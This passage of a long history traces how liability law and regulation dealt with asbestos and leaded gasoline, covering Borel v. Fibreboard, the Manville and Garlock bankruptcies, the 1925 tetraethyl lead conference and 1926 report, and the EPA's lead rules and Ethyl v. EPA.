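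Illinois covered Donohue's disease and let her claim proceed years after the exposure, which solved the problems that had defeated the New Jersey women. But she still had to collect the award. Requiring Radium Dial to buy insurance or make a larger deposit while it was still profitable would have helped her more than another favorable ruling.

### What Borel v. Fibreboard changed

Compensation schemes could also protect employers. In the early 1930s, New York workers began winning lawsuits over silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. Employers who had opposed adding silicosis to the state's compensation scheme then asked the state to add it, because the scheme would replace unpredictable jury awards with small fixed payments. DeVille and Steiner cite historians who found that few workers received much from the scheme afterward.

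A worker who received compensation could usually still sue companies other than the employer. This made little difference to the dial painters, because U.S. Radium both employed them and made the paint. But insulation workers typically worked for contractors and handled materials that other firms had made, so they could claim compensation from their employer's insurer and then sue the manufacturers.

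Clarence Borel did this in 1969, after 33 years as an insulation worker, mostly in Texas. Doctors had diagnosed him with asbestosis that year, and in 1970 they removed a lung and found mesothelioma. He died before the trial, and his widow took over the case. The jury set damages at $79,436. Four manufacturers had already settled for a total of $20,902, which left $58,534 for the remaining six to pay. They appealed, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the award in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973).

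Borel won because of strict liability. The jury found most of the manufacturers negligent, but it also found that Borel had been careless about his own safety, which at the time could defeat a negligence claim in Texas. To defeat a strict liability claim, the manufacturers had to show that he understood the danger and unreasonably chose to face it. Borel had known that the dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed that it "dissolves as it hits your lungs".

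The Fifth Circuit accepted that a dangerous product could be useful enough to sell. But the product was defective if the seller gave no adequate warning, because the worker had a right to decide whether the job was worth the risk. The duty to warn covered only dangers that the seller could reasonably have foreseen, so even under strict liability the jury had to consider what the manufacturers should have known.

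The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. A manufacturer had to keep up with the research and test its own product, rather than rely on others to warn of a danger. The six companies claimed that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulators until about 1968, but their own expert witness testified that asbestosis was common knowledge in the 1930s. None of the companies had ever tested its products' effects on insulation workers. They relied on a 1945 survey of navy shipyards that had found only three cases of asbestosis, but 95% of the men surveyed had done the work for less than ten years, which was usually too short for the disease to show.

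The duty to test might have changed the outcome for Irene La Porte's family. Judge Forman had said it was "a matter of conjecture" whether experts could have discovered the danger of dial painting if they had looked for it. That uncertainty helped U.S. Radium, although the company could have paid for the research. Under the reasoning in *Borel*, the company's failure to investigate would have counted against it.

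Some manufacturers argued that they had put warnings on their packages from 1964 or 1966. The labels said that inhaling asbestos "in excessive quantities over long periods of time may be harmful" and advised workers not to breathe the dust. The court called this advice "black humor", since insulators had no way to avoid the dust, and noted that the labels did not mention the diseases could be fatal.

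Borel also had to show whose asbestos had made him ill. He had used many brands, and nobody could tell which fibers had done the damage. Two manufacturers argued that he had first encountered their products too late, in 1962 and 1966, to have caused his disease. The court answered that each exposure could add to the harm. Since nobody could divide the injury among the companies, each was liable for all of it, and they had to work out their shares themselves.

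Finally, the companies tried the defense that had beaten La Porte. They said that Borel must have contracted asbestosis long before 1969, so the two-year limit for suing had passed. The court disagreed, relying in part on a 1949 Supreme Court decision about a locomotive fireman with silicosis. It held that the two years began when the worker learned of the disease or should have learned of it. Borel had sued within months of his diagnosis.

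### Internal documents and mass filing

The jury in Borel's case found that none of the companies had been grossly negligent, which ruled out punitive damages. The jurors had not seen the letters in which Sumner Simpson and Johns Manville's attorney agreed that the less people heard about asbestos, the better. After lawyers obtained those letters in 1978, they could show juries what executives had known, as well as what an expert should have known. In *Fischer v. Johns-Manville* (1986), New Jersey's highest court upheld punitive damages against the company.

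Punitive damages suit cases in which a company hid a hazard, because the company has probably avoided paying many of its victims. They work less well when thousands of people sue over the same conduct. Each jury can punish the company again, and money paid to early claimants as punitive damages is not available to compensate people who fall ill later.

Lawyers could reuse documents, expert witnesses and medical research from one case to the next, which made each additional claim cheaper to bring. U.S. Radium had bought out the one lawyer with this knowledge, but by 1980 too many lawyers had it for an asbestos company to do the same. Judges also tried to shorten the litigation. In 1981 a Texas trial judge ordered that some of the findings in *Borel* would apply automatically to a large group of later cases. The Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that order in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales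 Corporation*, so companies kept the right to contest those issues again, but they settled most claims, often in large batches.

### Johns-Manville and the compensation trusts

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, when it faced about 16,500 asbestos lawsuits and expected many more. Gee and Greenberg note that it was still profitable. The filing stopped the lawsuits while the company negotiated a way to pay present and future victims without closing. A former director later wrote that research, persistent warnings and serious dust control "could have saved lives" and probably the company's shareholders too.

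Under the reorganization plan, a trust took over the company's asbestos liabilities. Its funding included cash and a large block of the company's shares. People who fell ill could claim from the trust but could no longer sue the company. In 1994 Congress gave this arrangement a firmer legal basis in section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. A court can now send all present and future asbestos claims to a trust if at least 75% of the voting claimants approve and an independent representative acts for people who have not yet become ill. Asbestos diseases appear long after exposure, so without that representative, current claimants could agree to spend all the trust's money on themselves.

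Even so, the Manville trust ran short of money soon after it opened in 1988. It cut payments to 10% of a claim's value in 1995 and to 5% in 2001. At 5%, someone with a mesothelioma claim that the trust valued at $350,000 would receive $17,500. As with Radium Dial, claimants who won the right to compensation had no guarantee of full payment, although the Manville trust at least divided the shortfall among them by a fixed rule.

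*Asbestos Litigation* (2005), by Carroll and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, is still the most thorough estimate of the overall cost. They found that about 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002 and that companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion. Claimants kept about 42% of that money, so each dollar they received cost companies and insurers about $2.40. The claimants' lawyers and other legal expenses took 27%, and the defendants' legal costs took the remaining 31%.

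The trusts were meant to be cheaper than lawsuits. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that they had paid about 3.3 million claims, worth $17.5 billion, between 1988 and 2010, an average of roughly $5,300 per claim. Far fewer than 3.3 million people made these claims, because someone who had worked with several companies' products could claim from several trusts.

### Did the lawsuits reduce exposure?

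American asbestos use peaked at about 803,000 metric tons in 1973, the year of the appeals court's decision in *Borel*, and fell to about 359,000 tons by 1980. The timing is not enough to credit the lawsuits with this decline, because federal workplace limits had taken effect shortly before the peak and Irving Selikoff's studies had alarmed the public and the unions since 1964. More than half of the decline also came before Johns-Manville went bankrupt and before most claimants had sued.

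Europe provides a rough comparison because it had far less asbestos litigation. Gee and Greenberg report that asbestos imports into European Union countries also peaked in the mid-1970s, but stayed above 800,000 tons a year until 1980 and then fell to 100,000 tons in 1993. Asbestos use could evidently collapse without American-style lawsuits, but the decline started several years earlier in the United States. Liability may explain part of that difference. Companies can respond to lawsuits before losing them, and after *Borel* every manufacturer had reason to expect that continuing to sell asbestos would be expensive.

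The lawsuits came far too late to protect the people who were already ill. Borel first breathed asbestos at work in 1936, and the appeals court upheld his award 37 years later. At 5% interest, about $13,000 set aside in 1936 would have covered the whole $79,436 award, and the ten companies that eventually paid could have split that $13,000 between them. No manager in 1936 could have confidently foreseen even that bill, because the law that produced it did not exist yet.

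The lawsuits therefore mainly compensated people for past exposure. They probably hastened the end of asbestos use in the United States, and they strongly discouraged companies from returning to the business. It is much harder to argue that fear of lawsuits protected workers during the decades of heaviest exposure.

### Claims from people who were not ill, and the Garlock ruling

Making it easier to sue also encouraged weak claims. By the late 1990s, about 90% of new claimants did not have cancer, and many had scarring on an X-ray but little or no difficulty breathing. Some law firms found clients through mass screenings. In a 2004 study, Gitlin and colleagues asked independent specialists to reread 492 chest X-rays that plaintiffs' lawyers had used as evidence. The original readers had found possible asbestos damage in 96% of them and the independent readers in under 5%, a gap that differences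 in judgment can hardly explain.

Payments to people who were not impaired left less for people with cancer. Courts also had to decide whether to compensate people for fear alone. An appeal to the Fifth Circuit (1993) concerned mental anguish among people who had been exposed to asbestos but would probably never develop asbestosis.

Lawyers for these claimants replied, reasonably, that scarring is a real injury that can get worse, and that a limitation period that starts on discovery can force people to sue early. Someone who learned of slight scarring in 1990 and waited for serious symptoms might have found in 2000 that the deadline had passed. Some courts solved this by letting people register a claim and leave it inactive, or by treating a later cancer as a separate injury. Ohio and Texas passed laws in 2004 and 2005 requiring evidence of impairment before a case could go ahead. These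 measures kept weak claims from using up the compensation money and did not penalize people who waited.

Another complaint was that some lawyers withheld evidence in cases where the claimants really were dying. Garlock, a maker of gaskets containing asbestos, went bankrupt in 2010 and had to establish how much it owed people with mesothelioma. Their representatives put the figure at $1 billion to $1.3 billion, but in January 2014 Judge George Hodges set it at $125 million. He found that Garlock's past settlements were a poor guide to its real liability, because some plaintiffs' lawyers had withheld evidence that their clients had also breathed other companies' asbestos.

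Hodges had let Garlock investigate 15 cases it had already settled, and found that evidence had been withheld in every one. On average, these plaintiffs had disclosed exposure to the products of about two bankrupt companies while suing Garlock, but later filed claims with the trusts of about 19. The omissions mattered because Garlock's gaskets released relatively little asbestos. A jury that heard only about gaskets might blame them for a disease that was much more likely to have come from insulation.

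Critics of the ruling replied that the 15 cases could not show how common the practice was, because Garlock had picked them out of thousands. A trust may also accept weaker proof of exposure than a court would, so a later trust claim does not necessarily contradict earlier testimony. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that none of the trust officials it interviewed had found fraud in their audits. But those audits checked claims against each trust's own rules and were unlikely to catch a lawyer telling a court one thing and a trust another. Garlock eventually agreed to a $480 million settlement, nearly four times the judge's estimate.

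The ruling is strong evidence of misconduct in particular cases but provides little evidence about asbestos claims in general. The dispute was over which companies should pay the victims, not whether the victims were ill. This problem grew as the main asbestos producers went bankrupt and lawyers turned to firms like Garlock that had contributed less to the harm.

### Why leaded gasoline produced little liability

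Leaded gasoline exposed far more people than radium or asbestos did, yet the public brought almost no comparable lawsuits against its makers. Workers who handled the concentrated additive could identify their employer and their illness, but New Jersey listed lead poisoning as a compensable disease from 1924. A worker's claim there would usually have meant a modest fixed payment and no chance to question the company before a jury.

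For everyone else, the difficulty was proving that lead from gasoline had injured a particular person. Courts generally ask whether the defendant's product more likely than not caused the harm. If exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by a factor R, the share of cases among exposed people that the exposure explains is

(R − 1) ÷ R

When exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, it accounts for more than half of the cases among exposed people. In Selikoff's study, insulation workers died of cancers of the lung and its lining at 6.8 times the expected rate, so asbestos accounted for about 85% of those deaths. Mesothelioma is so rare without asbestos that a single case is strong evidence that asbestos caused it.

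Lead has no such signature at ordinary doses. It lowers the average IQ of a group of children by a few points, but a child who scores 96 might have scored 96 without exposure, so a doctor cannot tell whether lead lowered that child's score. Starting the limitation period when the victim discovers the injury therefore does little to help people who never discover that lead harmed them.

A city child in 1970 might also have taken in lead from old paint and water pipes as well as from exhaust. Clair Patterson's isotope measurements could link the lead in a city's air to gasoline, but they could not show how much of one child's IQ loss came from exhaust and how much from paint. In *Borel*, each defendant had sold Borel the same kind of hazardous product, so making them share the damages seemed fair. A gasoline company, by contrast, could blame landlords, paint makers, water utilities or the millions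 of motorists who had burned the fuel.

Even a parent who could prove the link would have had little reason to sue. Suppose, using invented figures, that exhaust lowered the IQ of each of ten million children by two points, and that each point was worth $5,000 in lifetime earnings. The total loss would be $100 billion, but each child's claim would be worth only $10,000, less than the cost of the expert witnesses. Combining the claims would spread that cost, but the lawyers would still have to account for differences in the children's homes and in how much lead they had absorbed from other sources.

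Leaded gasoline exposed almost everyone, so there was also no obvious group of victims to organize. The dial painters knew one another and the insulators had a union, but people harmed by leaded exhaust had no reason to think of themselves as victims.

Lawsuits over lead paint show one way around some of these problems. A group of California cities and counties sued three companies for creating a public nuisance, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million. The governments did not have to prove how much each child had lost, because they were asking for money to deal with paint still on the walls of identifiable homes. Most of the lead from exhaust had already blown away or settled into the soil, where it mixed with lead from paint.

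## How leaded gasoline was cleared in 1926 and removed after 1973

Lawsuits put almost no pressure on the makers of leaded gasoline, so any effective limit had to come from the government. Federal officials reviewed the fuel in 1925 and cleared it in January 1926. In 1973 the federal government ordered refiners to start removing the lead. Both times, scientists still disagreed about whether exhaust harmed the public, so better evidence can explain only part of the reversal.

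### The deaths of 1924

At the end of October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), count five deaths within five days and 35 severe poisonings among 49 workers. *Ethyl lead gas history* puts the deaths at seven.

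Thomas Midgley, the General Motors researcher who had led the search for the additive, blamed workers for ignoring warnings. He washed his hands in tetraethyl lead at a news conference to show that it was safe, although a year earlier he had taken a long vacation in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

Men had also died at General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's in Deepwater, New Jersey. The *New York Times* found over 300 cases of poisoning at Deepwater in two years. Workers there called the building "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned colleagues snatched at hallucinated insects.

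New York City banned leaded gasoline for more than three years, while New York State banned only the concentrated additive, which garages had been mixing into customers' tanks by hand. A driver who legally bought leaded gasoline in Buffalo could therefore face punishment for bringing it into New York City. The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales on May 5, 1925, two weeks before a Washington conference called by Surgeon General Hugh Cumming.

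### The conference of May 1925

The conference lasted less than eight hours. Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist, explained that he and his colleagues had paid their own way and could not stay longer. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Cumming began by saying that no federal law let his agency control leaded gasoline, even if it proved harmful. Henderson considered this gap far more important than the dispute over lead. He pointed out that the government would already have full authority over gasoline if it were a food.

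The companies argued that the country needed the additive. Charles Kettering, Ethyl's president, said that cars turned only about 5% of the energy in gasoline into useful work, and that higher-compression engines could be at least 50% more efficient. Frank Howard, who also spoke for Ethyl, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" and said it would be a blunder to give it up over fears rather than facts.

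DuPont's representative admitted that the company had made mistakes in designing its plant. He said it had learned to make dynamite and other dangerous products, and that nobody had shown symptoms since it corrected the ventilation. Midgley thought careful discipline would keep workers safe. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, reported that 18 of roughly 100 men at the Dayton plant had shown symptoms since the previous August. Kehoe took this as progress, but David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, considered it a high rate for any lead trade.

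Most of the critics accepted that a factory could be made reasonably safe, but they were more worried about exhaust. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American gasoline contained the additive, cars would spread 50,000 tons of lead a year, and he wanted proof that this was harmless before sales resumed. By the early 1970s the actual figure was about 200,000 tons. Edsall compared motorists and garage workers to house painters. Governments had largely failed to teach painters to handle lead safely, because painters worked alone and nobody could supervise them.

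Alice Hamilton made a similar argument, saying she knew of no lead trade that had become entirely safe, even with a conscientious employer and medical supervision. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" she asked. She also urged chemists to look for a substitute. During the First World War, Britain had coated its aircraft with a varnish containing a poisonous solvent. Twelve workers died, and British chemists found a replacement in 1917, when the country was desperate for planes.

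Henderson used measurements of carbon monoxide in New York's streets to calculate that someone who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead. A milligram a day was almost certain to cause poisoning. His estimate was probably much too high for most people. Clair Patterson's figures for 1965 imply that an average city dweller inhaled about 25 micrograms a day, a twentieth of that. Henderson was right that the exposure would be universal, but lead did its damage at doses well below those that worried him.

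Howard's best evidence was that leaded gasoline had been on sale for 27 months without a confirmed poisoning from its ordinary use. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department added that inspectors had checked filling stations across the state and found nothing. Rosner and Markowitz found a 1924 letter that Hayhurst had signed as a consultant to Ethyl, so he was not a neutral witness.

The lack of reported cases was also weak evidence because few doctors could have recognized one. Henderson said that local doctors in Danbury, Connecticut, had failed to diagnose mercury poisoning even in hat makers whose hands shook so badly that they could not lift a glass of water.

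One of Kehoe's experiments showed how easily lead could spread. He put leaded gasoline on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated, but both groups ended up with about the same amount of lead in their bodies. Someone had stored returned cans of the additive in the same room, and dust from them had reached all the animals. Kehoe replied, fairly, that the dust came from the concentrated additive and that motorists would never encounter such conditions. But the contamination had ruined his comparison, so the experiment could not show that the diluted fuel was safe either.

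Some officials supported the companies. Francis Patterson of Pennsylvania's labor department saw leaded gasoline as one more lead trade among hundreds, and expected street cleaning to wash the lead into the Hudson and East rivers. A Navy officer said leaded gasoline was the only satisfactory fuel for his aircraft.

New York's health commissioner proposed that the Surgeon General appoint a committee to study the fuel and that sales stop until it reported. Ethyl's representatives objected to the proposed halt because the company had already stopped sales voluntarily. The conference compromised by calling the company's decision "wise". It also resolved that the government should pay for the whole investigation and present the results at another public conference.

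### The study behind the 1926 report

The Surgeon General's committee (1926) had seven members, including Edsall, and about seven months to do its work. Its staff examined 252 men in Ohio, where some garages had used leaded gasoline since 1923. They gave each man a medical examination, measured the lead in his feces, and checked his blood for stippled red cells, which have dark specks that can indicate lead poisoning. Only the doctor who took the work history knew which group a man belonged to.

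| Group | Men | Above 0.1 mg of lead per gram of ash from feces | Above 0.3 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 | 35% | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 | 34% | 2% |
| Garage and station workers, unleaded | 21 | 47% | 6% |
| Garage and station workers, leaded | 57 | 71% | 15% |
| Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | 61 | 98% | 83% |

The two groups of drivers were practically identical. Garage workers who handled leaded gasoline excreted more lead than those who did not, and more of them had stippled cells, but none had recognizable lead poisoning after about two years of exposure. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided states adopted proper regulations.

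The comparison between drivers was much less informative than it looks, because both groups drove around Dayton, where leaded gasoline was in use, and drivers breathe a lot of exhaust from other people's cars. If leaded exhaust was contaminating the streets, it would have reached both groups. Ethyl had also sold only about 300 million gallons in 27 months, while the country was burning 12 billion gallons of gasoline a year, so nobody could yet study a city in which nearly every car used the fuel.

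The study was also small. If none of 134 exposed men becomes ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as about 2.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labor group, had told the conference that about 767,000 Americans worked in garages, at filling stations or as drivers. A rate of 2.2% would have meant nearly 17,000 cases among them. All 252 subjects were grown men, so the study provided no evidence about children.

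The committee recognized many of these limits. It warned that the small amounts of lead stored in garage workers' bodies might eventually cause poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

The government never carried out this research. Kehoe later explained that, because there was no evidence of immediate danger, people had thought it better for industry to pay for it, under the supervision of the Public Health Service. After the reassuring first result, looking for slower harm no longer seemed urgent. The Service was also short of money and had left the first study of exhaust to the Bureau of Mines for that reason. In 1922, one of its laboratory directors had suggested relying on industry's data because a government study might take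 a year.

In 1959, Ethyl asked the Public Health Service to accept a higher voluntary limit on lead in gasoline. The Service's advisers regretted that nobody had done the research recommended in 1926, but they did not object to the increase.

### Were there alternatives in the 1920s?

Kettering's own account contradicts the argument, often made in defense of leaded gasoline, that nothing else could have stopped engine knock at the time. He told the conference that his researchers had used alcohols and aromatics, a family of hydrocarbons that includes benzene, to obtain high compression without knock. Their standard for comparison was ordinary gasoline mixed with 40% benzol, a form of benzene made from coal. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* also concludes that Kettering and others at General Motors did not regard lead as the only option.

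The companies had a better argument about supply. A 40% benzol blend would have required 4.8 billion gallons of benzol in 1925, far more than the country's coke ovens could produce. A 20% alcohol blend would have required 2.4 billion gallons, also far more than was available during Prohibition. Tetraethyl lead worked at about one part in 1,300, so a chemical plant could supply a whole region.

Refiners could have adopted alternatives to lead gradually. The American Oil Company was already selling a benzol blend, and in 1927 Sun Oil introduced a high-quality unleaded gasoline that competed with Ethyl's for decades. Better refining methods followed in the 1930s. Without lead, engines would probably have improved more slowly and good fuel would have cost more for some years, but these drawbacks were much smaller than those of having no alternative.

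### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

In 1970, Congress filled the gap Henderson had pointed out. The Clean Air Act amendments of that year let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control or ban a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". They also let the EPA restrict fuels that damaged pollution controls.

The second power mattered because the same law required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. Carmakers planned to meet this target with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that uses metals such as platinum to turn these gases into carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the metal and stops the reaction, so General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded gasoline.

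In January 1973 the EPA ordered large filling stations to offer gasoline with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, to protect the catalytic converters that would arrive with the 1975 models. Leaded gasoline could then contain up to 4 grams per gallon. The rule did not depend on whether lead in exhaust harmed anyone, and older cars could keep using leaded fuel.

### The health rule of 1973

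A rule to protect people from the lead itself was much harder to pass. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* is a memoir by Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, the two officials who drafted the rule. Both had joined the EPA in 1971, almost straight from university. One senior official called them sacrificial lambs, and a lobbyist for a lead company offered Hanson a much better-paid job.

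*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* also describes strong opposition within the government. The health department thought the evidence was too weak, and many specialists feared that a campaign against gasoline would distract from lead paint, which caused the worst poisonings in children. Refiners predicted that up to 50 refineries might close. One small, old refinery eventually did, and its operator blamed the rule. The Arab oil embargo then made any measure that might use more crude oil look politically impossible.

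The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, relied on a formula linking lead in the air to lead in the blood. Critics showed that the studies behind it had not separated the effect of lead in the air from that of other sources. The agency then asked scientists seven questions about the hazard, and after their replies it turned its attention to dust. Lead from exhaust settled near roads, where small children got it on their hands and swallowed it. The second proposal aimed to reduce people's total exposure to lead without claiming to know a safe level in the air.

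The rule might still have stalled, but the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to force a decision, and in October 1973 the court gave the EPA 30 days to make one. John Sawhill, a senior official in the White House budget office, sided with the agency against several other departments. The EPA issued the rule on November 28. The final version required each refiner to lower the average lead content of its gasoline in steps to 0.5 grams per gallon, below the 0.6 grams in the agency's announcement.

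### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

Ethyl, DuPont and other companies challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In December 1974 a three-judge panel set it aside by two votes to one. All nine judges then reheard the case, and in March 1976 they restored the rule by five votes to four. The court's decision in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) depended largely on what "will endanger" meant.

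The companies argued that the word "will" required proof of actual harm. They also argued that lead from gasoline had to be dangerous even without the lead people absorbed from food, water and paint. Either requirement would probably have defeated the rule, because a doctor cannot tell where the lead in a child's blood came from.

Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, rejected both arguments. He reasoned that people can be endangered even if the harm never happens, as when a hurricane threatens a town but leaves it untouched. A law that allows action against a danger must allow it before the injury occurs, so the EPA needed to show only "a significant risk of harm". Wright added that either a small chance of severe harm or a larger chance of milder harm could qualify.

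The majority also let the EPA consider lead from all sources together. Diet was the largest source for most people but hard to control. Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, and refiners could stop adding lead to gasoline. If a child's blood already contained a worrying amount of lead, even a small amount from exhaust could matter.

The judges then had to decide whether the evidence gave the EPA a rational basis for its conclusion, not whether they would have reached the same conclusion themselves. Wright accepted that some of the studies were inconclusive, but thought an agency working at the edge of scientific knowledge could draw reasonable conclusions from all of them together, without proving each step from car exhaust to illness in children.

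Judge Malcolm Wilkey dissented, joined by two colleagues, and a fourth judge dissented separately. Wilkey argued that the best evidence of future harm is harm that has already happened. This was a strong objection because Americans had been burning leaded gasoline for 50 years, and if it injured the public, the EPA should have been able to find the injuries.

The weakness of this argument is that suitable research had not been done throughout the 50 years of use, and Herbert Needleman's study of children's teeth would not appear for another three years. Under Wilkey's standard, the EPA would have had to wait for evidence that became much easier to collect once lead levels had fallen.

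The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 1977 Congress endorsed the majority's approach by amending the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

### The 1985 analysis and lead credits

The 1973 rule had a weakness. It limited the average across all of a refiner's gasoline, including unleaded. If u is the unleaded share, each leaded gallon could contain

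0.5 ÷ (1 − u) grams of lead

A refiner could put 1 gram of lead in each gallon of its leaded gasoline if half of its gasoline was unleaded, and 2.5 grams if 80% was. As drivers bought new cars, refiners could comply without reducing the lead in the fuel that older cars burned. In 1982, after the Reagan administration had considered relaxing the rule, the EPA closed this loophole by limiting leaded gasoline itself to 1.1 grams per gallon.

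The agency then considered a much lower limit of 0.1 grams. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), its economists estimated that this would cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and produce benefits worth about $7.8 billion.

| Benefit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Less heart disease and high blood pressure in men | 5,897 |
| Lower car maintenance costs | 914 |
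| Medical care and special schooling for children | 600 |
| Less pollution from damaged converters | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |

The EPA did not rely on the largest estimated benefit, which came from lower blood pressure, because the research linking lead to blood pressure was so new. Without that benefit, the total was still about three times the cost. Savings on car maintenance alone would have justified the rule, because leaded gasoline corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs. The estimated benefit for children was slightly less than the cost, but it left out most of the harm. It counted the expense of treating and teaching children with high blood lead, but not the small losses of intelligence among other children.

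Leaded gasoline was usually cheaper, so more than a tenth of drivers whose cars needed unleaded fuel were using leaded. This ruined their converters, and the table includes the resulting pollution.

The EPA lowered the limit to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986. To reduce the cost, it let refiners trade lead credits. For example, under a 1.1-gram limit, a modern refinery that made 100 million leaded gallons with 0.9 grams each would use 20 million grams less than its allowance. It could sell that amount to an older refinery, which could then make 100 million gallons with 1.3 grams each. Together they would use the same amount of lead as if both had met the limit. From 1985 refiners could also save credits for later use, which the EPA expected to cut their costs by up to $226 million. The credits expired at the end of 1987, so they gave older refineries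 time to install equipment but no permanent exemption.

### What lowered the lead in people's blood

In national health surveys, Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per deciliter. The decline closely followed the amount of lead refiners used, including its seasonal ups and downs, a pattern that paint and food could hardly have produced. According to *A Personal Perspective*, the share of young children with blood lead above 10 micrograms per deciliter fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002, although cleaner food and less lead paint also contributed.

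The catalytic converter was responsible for most of the early decline in gasoline lead. American gasoline averaged about 2.2 grams of lead per gallon around 1970. In 1984 about 40% of gasoline was still leaded, at no more than 1.1 grams per gallon, so the average across all gasoline was about 0.44 grams, or 80% less. If leaded gasoline had stayed at 2.2 grams, the growth of unleaded fuel alone would have cut the average by 60%, to 0.88 grams. By this rough calculation, converters account for about three-quarters of the fall up to 1984 and limits on leaded gasoline for the rest.

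Health evidence mattered more after that. The 1985 rule cut the lead in each gallon of leaded gasoline by another 91%, years before the last older cars left the road. Without it, many children would have grown up during those years with more lead in their blood. Bridbord and Hanson also saw the health rule as insurance in case carmakers invented a pollution control that worked with leaded fuel.

I think the catalytic converter would have ended the use of leaded gasoline on American roads even without the health evidence, though probably several years later. I am much less sure that the health evidence would have been enough on its own. The 1973 rule survived by one vote, at a time when carmakers already needed unleaded gasoline and refiners had to supply it. In 1925, by contrast, General Motors owned part of the lead business. The federal ban that took effect in 1996 was easy to adopt partly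 because hardly anyone still sold the fuel.

### MTBE and other substitutes

Refiners replaced lead partly by making more high-octane gasoline components, including aromatics. Industry witnesses had warned in 1972 that aromatics could cause cancer. One aromatic, benzene, does cause cancer, and the EPA later limited it. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of studies from many countries, also warns against replacing lead with manganese, which can damage the nervous system.

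Methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE) caused the most trouble of the substitutes for lead. Refiners began adding it in 1979 to raise octane, and used much more after Congress required cleaner-burning gasoline in 1990. MTBE dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly, so it traveled far from leaking underground tanks. At a few dozen parts per billion, it makes water taste like turpentine. Santa Monica, California, lost about half its water supply in 1996 when it had to close contaminated wells.

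The Clean Air Act only partly guarded against harmful substitutes. Before banning an additive, the EPA had to find that its likely replacements would not produce equally or more dangerous emissions. This test covered exhaust but not fuel leaking from tanks. In 2002 a California jury found that two companies had acted with malice by failing to warn of MTBE's hazard. By the time Congress extended the EPA's power over fuels to water pollution in 2005, several states had banned MTBE.

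MTBE was still a much better additive than lead. There is limited evidence that it harms people at the levels found in water, and they usually notice the taste and stop drinking the water before it could harm them. The mistake was to use MTBE nationwide before studying how it would behave in groundwater, much as the 1926 committee had cleared leaded gasoline before anyone knew the effects of widespread use.

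### The last users

Many poorer countries kept using leaded gasoline long after the United States gave it up. Some had old refineries that could not easily make a substitute, and Innospec, the remaining producer of tetraethyl lead, stood to profit from the delay. In 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive. A campaign led by the UN's environment program helped the remaining countries switch, and Algeria was the last to do so, in 2021.

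The phase-out of leaded gasoline did not cover aircraft. The American piston-engine planes that still burn leaded fuel in 2026 produce about 70% of the lead that enters the country's air. In October 2023 the EPA formally found that these emissions endanger public health, but the finding alone does not restrict the fuel. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved an unleaded fuel for piston aircraft in 2022, although some owners reported damage to paint and seals, and distribution has been slow. In 2024 Congress generally required airports already selling leaded fuel to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless a suitable unleaded fuel is available sooner. Engines that need high-octane fuel burn most of the supply, and engine knock during takeoff is dangerous because the pilot cannot simply stop.

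## Why asbestos had exposure limits decades before it was banned

The United States banned leaded gasoline for road use 23 years after setting the first national limit on it. Asbestos took much longer. Britain regulated asbestos dust in 1931 but did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The United States set its first general workplace limit on asbestos in 1971 and is still phasing out the last uses in 2026.

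### The British warnings, 1898–1917

Lucy Deane's 1898 warning drew on a factory visit with her superior, Adelaide Anderson. *Too little, too late?* (Bartrip, 1998), a history of the British rules, reports that workers there were sifting and carding (combing) asbestos with no ventilation. Deane also explained that such a hazard was hard to prove because every unhealthy trade has a few old workers who seem to thrive, and only death statistics can show how many colleagues they have outlived. She thought inspectors had no practical way to collect those statistics.

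A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said that ten people worked in the carding room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. He died in 1900 with badly scarred lungs. Murray described the case to the government's compensation inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were said to be taking considerable trouble to control dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The inquiry left asbestos off its list, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers.

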